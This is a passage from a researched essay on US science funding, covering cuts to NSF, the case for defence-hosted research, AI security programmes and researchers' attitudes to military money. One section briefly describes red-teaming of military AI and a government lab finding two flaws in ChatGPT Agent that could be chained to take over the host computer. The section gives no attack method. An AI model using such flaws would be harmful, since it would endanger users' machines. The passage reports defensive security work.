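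The same dispute is under way for 2027. The White House has asked for just under $4 billion, and the House bill again offers $7.0 billion, a 20% cut, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026). The Senate's spending leaders have proposed a modest increase, according to McKenzie's *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (2026).

Over the past year, NSF withheld $1.4 billion that Congress had meant for research, the New York Times found in a report quoted by Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026). That was about a fifth of NSF's main research budget and several times the cut Congress had voted for. Stand Up for Science Foundation, which campaigns for research funding, argues in *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* that the 2027 appropriations law needs stronger rules to stop the government delaying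 or redirecting money. Congress had not agreed on such rules by November.

NSF has also lost many of the people who run it. In April 2026 the White House dismissed every member of the National Science Board, which sets NSF's policies and had endorsed expert review of proposals only months earlier. The seats were still empty in September. By then NSF had gone sixteen months without a permanent director and had lost about a third of its staff since January 2025. According to FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026), the House bill would still give the board an extra $50,000.

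Widder, who has spent much of his career advocating for NSF, traces the board's weakness to 2012, when Congress stopped requiring the Senate to confirm its members. Confirmation might have made the dismissals politically harder and would have given senators a say over replacements. But presidents also dismiss Senate-confirmed officials, so the old rule might not have prevented the dismissals.

Widder calculates that the 2027 request would cut the share of proposals NSF can fund from 19% to 7%. The White House budget office has also proposed a rule that would let political appointees, rather than expert reviewers, choose which research proposals receive federal grants. Kratsios defended the change by saying that fewer grants now aim for groundbreaking ideas. Supporters of the ARPA model make a similar complaint but want programme managers, not political appointees, to choose.

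### Has the defence department protected its research?

These events give some support to David Mowery's argument that defence research has firmer political backing. In its 2027 budget request, the White House proposed to cut NSF by 55% and to increase DARPA's funding. Defence basic research, which is much like the work NSF funds, faced a cut of only 9% from its regular 2026 budget.

The way Congress divides up spending may also help. The bill that funds NSF also funds federal law enforcement, space exploration and the census. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81 billion for all of them together and notes that the 2030 census will need substantial extra money. NSF has to compete with the census for funding, while DARPA competes with other defence programmes within a much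 larger budget.

But the protection does not extend to everything the Pentagon funds. Basic research is shrinking while the defence budget as a whole grows, and the Army's basic research would lose a quarter of its regular funding. The subject of the research also mattered. The 2026 request would cut NSF's mainly AI programmes by 25%, less than half the cut proposed for the agency as a whole. DARPA also reported a 25% cut to its AI programmes that year. On that measure, AI research fared no better in the defence department, although DARPA may have moved some of the work to other headings. Its reported spending on electronics was due to rise by 37%.

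One administration's choices are also weak evidence about what the next will do. During the Vietnam War, Pentagon funding made university research a target in Congress. DARPA's legal position would not have stopped a president from dismissing its director or asking Congress to halve its budget. DARPA has been safer than NSF since 2025 mainly because the White House wants the work DARPA does. A civilian agency can receive the same support, as the energy department has with the Genesis Mission.

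### Three programmes on AI reliability and security

AI systems make mistakes, and attackers can sometimes cause them deliberately. A defence agency, a civilian standards body and a civilian agency modelled on DARPA are all working on this problem, but they direct the work in quite different ways.

DARPA's SABER programme aims to find out how well AI-enabled battlefield systems withstand attack. Its call for proposals, *HR001125S0009 SABER*, asks for methods and tools that would let a "red team", a group that attacks a system to expose its weaknesses, test military AI quickly under realistic conditions. The armed forces should be able to use the results to judge whether they can rely on a system before they use it in combat.

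SABER is one of several such efforts. DARPA has revived the name of J. C. R. Licklider's Information Processing Techniques Office. In its general call, *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide*, the office seeks AI that soldiers can understand and trust, and AI that needs far less energy, so that it can run on equipment in the field. Another of the office's programmes, described in *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)*, concerns AI without central control.

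The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian measurement and standards agency. It opened as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Its staff test companies' AI models, particularly for national security risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They choose what to test within the administration's priorities and do much of the work themselves instead of paying outside teams to compete.

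CAISI's main advantage is its relationship with AI companies. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. In 2025 its staff found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can carry out tasks on a computer. An attacker could have combined them to take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day.

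ARIA, the British research agency, launched Safeguarded AI in 2024 with £59 million. Its programme director, David Dalrymple, wanted to give AI the kind of mathematical safety guarantees that engineers expect in aviation or nuclear power. To use an AI system to balance supply and demand on an electricity grid, for example, researchers would first build a mathematical model of the grid and state what must never happen, such as a blackout in a hospital. The AI would then have to supply a proof that its plan keeps the risk below an agreed limit. A separate, much simpler program would check the proof and block the plan if the proof failed.

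| | SABER | CAISI | Safeguarded AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | US defence department | US Commerce Department | Independent British civilian agency |
| Goal | Test military AI against attack | Measure the abilities and risks of companies' models | Prove that an AI system's actions are safe |
| Who chooses the work | Programme manager, with approval from above | CAISI's staff, within government priorities | Programme director, with approval from above |
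| Secret information | Available through the department to people with clearance | Available through work with defence and intelligence agencies | Not central to the work |
| Companies' models | Depends on the department's contracts | Voluntary agreements with companies | Method does not need access to a model's inner workings |
| Main users | Armed forces | AI companies and government agencies | Operators of systems such as power grids |

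SABER and Safeguarded AI both follow the ARPA model. Their host agencies seem to have influenced their choice of problem more than their management. A civilian agency would struggle to run SABER, because the testers need military equipment and some knowledge of how an enemy might attack it. A defence department could easily have funded Safeguarded AI, which is close to pure mathematics in places, but would probably have asked for a military example instead of one from the drug industry.

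CAISI is a civilian body with a security purpose that works directly with the companies building the most capable AI. It costs very little. In 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million to set it up. A company may be more willing to show an unreleased model to a standards body than to a part of the Pentagon, which might want to use the model in weapons. But companies give CAISI access voluntarily, and it cannot force them to hand over a model or fix a flaw.

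All three have the same difficulty showing that they work. A red team can show that a system has a weakness but not that it has no others. A proof covers only the risks in the mathematical model, so it would not prevent a failure the researchers had left out. It would be useful to give all three groups the same AI system, perhaps one that plans deliveries, and compare the problems they find. Both armed forces and civilian companies use such systems, so neither kind of host would have an obvious advantage.

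### Public money and company spending

Companies now spend far more on AI than governments do. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. The whole US government spent about $4.2 billion on AI research that year, even on the broad count. These figures aren't directly comparable, because most of the companies' money went on buildings and equipment, not all of it for AI, while the government's figure covers research. The Pentagon's $46 billion infrastructure request is a closer match. If Congress approved all of it, it would equal about 11% of what those four companies spent in 2025.

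Senator Elissa Slotkin told defence officials at the May hearing that private companies were leading this change in warfare, and that the officials had to manage relationships with companies they did not control. The department funded the leading AI laboratories in the 1960s, but now has to buy from companies that mostly serve other customers.

The department has been buying AI tools quickly. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, said at the hearing that 1.4 million of its 3 million people had used its new AI tools, up from 80,000. The department had also signed agreements with almost all the leading AI developers to put their models on its classified networks. But these contracts are small for the companies. Those it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025 were worth up to $200 million each.

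A small customer has little power to change a general product. Suppose a company earns $20 billion a year, including $200 million from the Pentagon. If the Pentagon wants a change that would drive away 2% of the company's other business, agreeing would cost the company almost $400 million, so it would do better to lose the contract. Mowery's argument about military purchasing is now much weaker for general-purpose models, because millions of civilian customers buy the early, unreliable versions of AI.

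The argument still works for AI that only armed forces want. No civilian company needs a targeting system that keeps working while an enemy tries to deceive it, so the department remains the main customer and can set the terms. It could, for example, refuse to buy any battlefield AI that fails the tests SABER develops. Suppliers would then have a strong reason to make their systems more robust, even if DARPA had paid for only a small part of the research. A civilian agency could develop the same tests but could not make the armed forces insist on them.

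Michael's reorganisation might make this easier. He now oversees DARPA and the offices that buy commercial technology and run the department's AI systems, an arrangement he says will reduce duplication. According to DARPA's website, Stephen Winchell, its director since May 2025, previously led an AI and autonomy portfolio elsewhere in the Pentagon. These connections could help DARPA's results reach users, but they could also draw the agency into short-term work, as the wars in Vietnam and Iraq did. Michael has cut the department's list of priority technologies from 14 to six, and the AI entry is "applied artificial intelligence".

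A defence host has fewer advantages for research on the general-purpose models that companies sell to everyone. OpenAI's repair of ChatGPT Agent protected both civilian and government users, and it resulted from the work of a small civilian office with access to the product. Publicly funded research can also take on work that companies neglect because it will not make money soon, such as mathematical guarantees or AI that needs much less power. DARPA, NSF and ARIA can all fund this work. But if NSF loses half its budget, many of the university researchers who might do it will have to seek money from the defence department or the companies.

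## Grant calls, surveys and dissent: what defence funding does to research and researchers

Critics of military funding think it gradually changes what scientists study, whom they train and who trusts their results. A university researcher who replaces a lost NSF grant with a defence grant may carry on with exactly the same work, but these critics doubt that this happens often. The evidence comes mostly from funding calls, the history of physics and surveys, and none of it measures these changes directly.

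### Battlefield uses in calls for basic research

Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, looked for military aims in the defence department's requests for research proposals. (David Gray Widder is not the NSF advocate of the same surname.) They started with 46,175 US government funding calls from late 2007 to late 2023, selected the 9,292 from the defence department, and kept the 7,187 documents in PDF format. They built a searchable database and used software to group calls whose titles differed by only a few characters, usually the year, so they could follow a programme over time. They also used a statistical model to sort passages into 40 topics. They used these tools to choose documents to read closely and did not try to count how common military language was.

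Some of the clearest examples come from programmes for basic research. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship invited "blue sky" research with no specific application in mind, but it required a link to long-term national security needs, and its aims included training students for the defence workforce. In a call for historically Black colleges, Army officials suggested that research on lidar, which measures distance with laser light, could help aim artillery. Another basic research call concerned an "Internet of Battlefield Things".

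AI gradually spread into other subjects. In 2016 the fellowship's neuroscience topic covered ways to help soldiers cope with lack of sleep and too much data, and brain-computer interfaces that might aid recovery from brain injuries. In later years officials wanted neuroscientists to find new ideas for AI and the interfaces to connect soldiers with AI systems.

Widder and colleagues also noticed a recurring argument that they call "one small problem". Officials praise a method, then justify more research by pointing out that it does not yet work in realistic conditions. In a 2021 call, for example, officials praised reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, for its success at chess and Go, but questioned whether it would work on practical problems. Civilian funders probably argue similarly, but in a defence call the realistic conditions tend to be military.

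The authors conclude that the label "basic research" shelters scientists from moral questions about military uses of their work. The grant calls are good evidence that officials had military uses in mind, but much weaker evidence about the scientists, who may have thought hard about those uses before applying.

The calls also don't show what researchers did with the money. An applicant can add a paragraph about the battlefield to a proposal and then do the research they had already planned. The right phrases could make almost any project sound relevant under the Mansfield Amendment, too. Widder and colleagues call their analysis indicative and accept that a study of the awards would deepen it. Such a study could compare successful proposals with the papers that followed. Reading civilian agencies' calls in the same way would also help, since NSF too asks applicants to explain how their work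 will benefit society.

### Did military money distort physics?

Historians have had a similar argument about American physics since 1987, when Paul Forman published an article on military funding and the origins of the laser. In the lecture slides *Cold War Classroom*, Kaiser (2020) cites Forman's figures that the military supplied 96% of the money for academic physics research in 1949 and 98% in 1954. These figures probably include money from the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency.

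Forman argued that physicists only thought they were in control. Their sponsors rarely told them what to do, but moved the field towards techniques and devices that the armed forces could use by choosing what to pay for. Daniel Kevles, another historian, instead saw physicists as partners in the national security state who helped to shape its research policy. He also objected to the word "distortion", because it implies that physics has a natural course from which money can divert it.

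The historian Stuart Leslie's book *The Cold War and American Science* describes how military priorities shaped research at MIT and Stanford. According to *Science policy and the Cold War* (2017), a blog post about the book, Leslie thought the universities would otherwise have chosen different directions. Physics Today's *Cold War science* describes a similar argument by Benjamin Wilson about nonlinear optics, the study of how materials respond to very intense light. Wilson traces the field to hopes in the early 1960s of shooting down missiles with lasers. But the same article reports that half of the Office of Naval Research's research and development money went to nonmilitary work, mostly at universities.

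Wilson's example suggests that military money changed the direction of physics, but it does not show that physics became worse, since nonlinear optics turned out to have many civilian uses. To show harm, a historian would need to know what physicists would have discovered with the same money and no military sponsor. Without that money, many of them might have discovered less.

### What AI researchers would have studied otherwise

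Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026), in *The implicated scientist*, apply an argument like Forman's to AI. They are AI researchers in Montreal who want their colleagues to refuse military money. Drawing on work by Yarden Katz, they argue that military sponsors encouraged AI researchers to think of intelligence as solving abstract puzzles, an approach that suits tasks such as recognising objects for surveillance. They would prefer AI that communities help design for their own narrow purposes.

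Some of the ideas these critics object to are older than ARPA's support for AI. The proposal for the privately funded Dartmouth workshop of 1956 already covered language, abstraction and neural networks. In Britain, where a civilian research council was an important funder, researchers also worked on robots and automatic reasoning. This suggests that AI would have included these subjects without ARPA, though British researchers knew the American work well and may have been following its lead. The main difference might have been that the field was smaller and spread across more universities.

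Forman's argument fits AI best in the 1960s and 1970s, when ARPA supplied most of the money and favoured three laboratories. It fits the recent past less well. Widder and colleagues found that in 2017 and 2018 defence officials complained about the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Several calls barred applicants from using it. AI researchers carried on with deep learning, much of it paid for by companies, and from about 2020 the officials accepted it. Officials also tended to ask for new techniques soon after these had become popular among academics. By then researchers influenced the department at least as much as it influenced them.

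Sudden funding changes, such as DARPA's cuts to university computer science after 2001, could provide a better test of whether grants steer research. If computer scientists who lost DARPA grants changed subject more than similar colleagues who had never had one, the grants had probably influenced what they studied. If they continued the same work with NSF money, the sponsor had mattered less.

Funding can also influence a field through the people it trains, which is harder to see in published papers. In 1978 a panel under President Carter's science adviser wanted the Pentagon's research programme to create "a pool of research scientists" who knew the department's needs and would be available to help with military problems, according to Science for the People. The 2024 fellowship call had much the same aim. A student on such a grant might do entirely civilian research and still leave with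 military contacts that lead to a defence job.

### How researchers feel about defence money

The most detailed survey about working for the defence department is Aiken, Kagan and Page's *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (2020), whose title quotes two of the replies. The researchers, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), asked AI specialists at American companies how they felt about working on AI projects that the department funded. Some 38% were positive, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter were negative.

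Willingness to do defence work depended heavily on the project. Aiken and colleagues described one of five imaginary defence contracts, chosen at random, to each person. Of the 21 people offered a project to predict extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States, 86% were willing to work on it. Only eight of the 19 people (42%) offered a project on augmented reality headsets for American soldiers in battle were willing. Because the groups were so small, the true figure for the headset project among similar specialists could be anywhere from about a quarter to almost two thirds. Even so, the preference for humanitarian work over battlefield work was statistically significant when the researchers combined the American and international versions of each project.

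Respondents were most often attracted by interesting problems and most often worried about how the department would use the results. Most said they would be more willing if the money was only for basic research. If Widder and colleagues are right that basic research also serves military aims, some of these respondents may be relying on a distinction between basic and military research that the department does not make.

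For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed people who had published at two leading AI conferences about whether other researchers should work on particular military uses of AI. About 58% were strongly opposed to work on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, but only 6% were strongly opposed to work on military logistics. Almost a third said they would resign, or threaten to, if their own organisation decided to work on such weapons, though this is much easier to say in a survey than to do.

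The defence department helped to pay for that survey through Minerva, its social science programme. Respondents working in the United States gave the US military an average of 0.73 out of 3 for how much they trusted it to develop AI in the public interest, while the American public gave it 1.56. In this case at least, defence money did not stop researchers from publishing results the department might not have liked.

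Newer surveys show a similar pattern. Most of the software engineers surveyed by the RAND Corporation were comfortable with many military uses of AI, but 71% were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised, according to CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*. The most recent large survey is O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues' *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). Its respondents, most of them at universities, were much less enthusiastic about government funding for military AI than for AI in health or education.

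| Survey | Year of survey | Who answered | Answers | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | Authors at two AI conferences | 524 | 17% |
| Aiken and colleagues | 2020 | AI specialists at US companies | 160 | 4% |
| RAND | 2021 | Software engineers | 1,178 | 1.1% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 2024 | Authors of AI papers | 4,260 | 7.6% |

Even these low rates may overstate participation. The 7.6% seems to include everyone who started the questionnaire, while the 4,260 people in the analysis were only about 4% of those invited. CSET later gave its own survey's response rate as 1.4%, with 164 responses. Strong views about the military may have made people more or less likely to reply, but nobody knows which.

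None of the four surveys asked university AI researchers whether they would accept a defence grant for their own work, or offered respondents the same project under different sponsors. All of CSET's hypothetical contracts came from the defence department, so its experiment shows that the project matters but can't show whether the sponsor does. CSET could easily test this by repeating the experiment and telling half of the respondents that the money came from NSF.

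Staff objections can affect what a company does, at least for a while. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse images for the Pentagon. Google did not renew the contract, though it later returned to defence work. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) notes that some companies cite the ethical concerns of staff or investors when they avoid defence contracts, but finds little research on this beyond individual cases.

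### Publication, foreign staff and secrecy

Researchers who have no moral objection may still worry about losing the right to publish. In the United States the main protection is a directive that President Reagan issued in 1985. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Under the directive, the government should leave such research unrestricted as far as possible, and if national security requires secrecy, the agency should normally classify the work.

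The directive applies to civilian agencies as well as the Pentagon. Under Pentagon guidance from 2010, fundamental research normally includes all work under budget code 6.1 and any 6.2 work on a university campus. Rare exceptions include applied research that would probably reveal how well a military system performs. A professor with an ordinary defence grant can therefore usually publish as freely as one with an NSF grant. Restrictions are more likely in advanced technology development, and when a university works as a subcontractor for a defence company whose own contract limits publication.

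Restrictions on publication can also limit who works on a project. Under American export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States counts as exporting it, and the university may need a licence. Fundamental research is generally exempt, but a university can lose the exemption by letting a sponsor decide what it may publish. A publication clause in a contract could therefore prevent a foreign doctoral student from joining the project. Classified work is more restrictive, because security clearances generally require US citizenship. These rules matter a great deal in AI, where American universities rely heavily on foreign students.

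Carnegie Mellon University, which gets 42% of its research funding from the defence department, tries to keep open and restricted work apart. Its policy normally requires that researchers be free to publish. It allows restricted work in separate, semi-autonomous units, and in academic departments only as an exception.

Such a policy works best if the university knows about the restrictions before the research begins. In *Defence Research in Universities*, Geraint Rees (2026) warns that funders usually decide whether to classify research, sometimes after it has started. He wants the government to tell universities early which work it is likely to classify. Rees oversees research at University College London but was writing in a personal capacity, and about Britain, where the rules are different.

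Moving the research to a civilian agency would not remove these limits. Export controls apply regardless of who funds the research, and the energy department's weapons laboratories do a great deal of secret work. But most NSF-funded research is open, so the researchers who do it face such restrictions less often.

### Civil clauses

Some German universities have adopted civil clauses, voluntary institution-wide commitments to do research only for peaceful, civilian purposes. The idea goes back to the founding of the Technical University of Berlin in 1946, when the Allies wanted to keep German science from serving another war. Japan's national science council made a similar commitment in 1950 and repeated it in 2017, two years after the defence ministry began funding university research directly.

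European governments have recently put pressure on this separation. In 2024 the European Commission called for more research with both civilian and military aims, and Germany's research ministry wanted closer cooperation between civilian and military institutions. Bavaria passed a law that year forbidding its universities to adopt civil clauses. At DESY, a large physics laboratory in Hamburg, the directors asked whether to keep excluding military research, and opponents started a petition.

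In *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities*, Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues (2025) argue for keeping the clauses. They belong to a group that campaigns for peaceful science. They point out that Hitler publicly insisted in the 1930s that German rearmament was only for protection, and that most German scientists ended up working or fighting for the war effort. They also fear that military projects will take money from civilian research and bring secrecy into laboratories that rely on international cooperation. CERN has barred military work since its founding and worked with scientists from both sides during the Cold War.

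A civilian mission can make cooperation easier, but governments can still end it. After Russia invaded Ukraine, CERN decided not to renew its agreements with Russian and Belarusian institutes when they expired in 2024, although CERN still did no military research. Altmann and colleagues opposed the decision.

The main argument against civil clauses is that nobody can reliably separate civilian from military research. Rees points out that the same algorithms can guide self-driving cars and weapons, so a strict ban would stop a lot of useful science and a loose one would be arbitrary. Germany's constitution also protects academic freedom, so a university can't easily stop a professor from accepting defence money. Rees would rather judge each project by its openness, its partners and the freedom to publish. He also thinks researchers who take part might influence how the armed forces use AI.

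Rees's university could gain from larger defence budgets, but his argument is convincing for general-purpose research such as machine learning. It is less convincing for research on missile guidance, which a university can recognise as military without settling every borderline case.

The wording of a university's clause determines whether the host department matters. If the clause rules out money from the defence ministry, the university could still work for SPRIND but not for the Cyberagentur. If it bars research with a military purpose, moving a weapons project to a civilian agency makes no difference. Rees notes that some universities might refuse a national defence ministry's money but accept European Union money for very similar work, which suggests that the funder's name sometimes matters more to them than the research.

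### Leaving high-risk research to the military

Some researchers take defence money because they think no civilian agency would fund their idea. Floyd Reed, a biologist in Hawaii, studies ways of altering wild populations, such as mosquitoes that spread disease. Current and former DARPA staff told him that the military has to do high-risk research because NSF and the National Institutes of Health cannot. "I completely disagree," he wrote in *Evolutionary Genetic Engineering in the Indo-Pacific* (2018). He thinks civilian agencies should fund such research themselves, and that they leave it to the military because of habit and lopsided budgets.

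Reed compares a defence research budget of $66 billion in 2015 with $29 billion for the National Institutes of Health and $6 billion for NSF. Little of the defence money goes to science, so the gap in science funding is much smaller than the gap between these budgets.

His stronger argument is that people may reject a useful technology if they associate it with the military. From 1969 the World Health Organization, the US Public Health Service and the Indian government's medical research council studied mosquito control in India, including the release of sterile insects. Newspapers accused the project of testing biological warfare for the US military. Reed thinks this was very probably untrue, but the project closed in 1975, at least three years early. Civilian organisations ran the project, but that did not prevent the suspicion. Reed largely blames poor communication, and notes that the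 Public Health Service shared information with the military. The accusations would have been even harder to answer if DARPA had paid for the project.

The DARPA staff had a point about the caution of peer review, and it is a reason to change how civilian agencies fund research. A government can do that without moving the research to the Pentagon, by following the example of ARPA-E or Robert Cook-Deegan's proposal for the National Institutes of Health. Civilian funding of this kind would suit Reed's mosquitoes, which health agencies and conservation groups might want to use.
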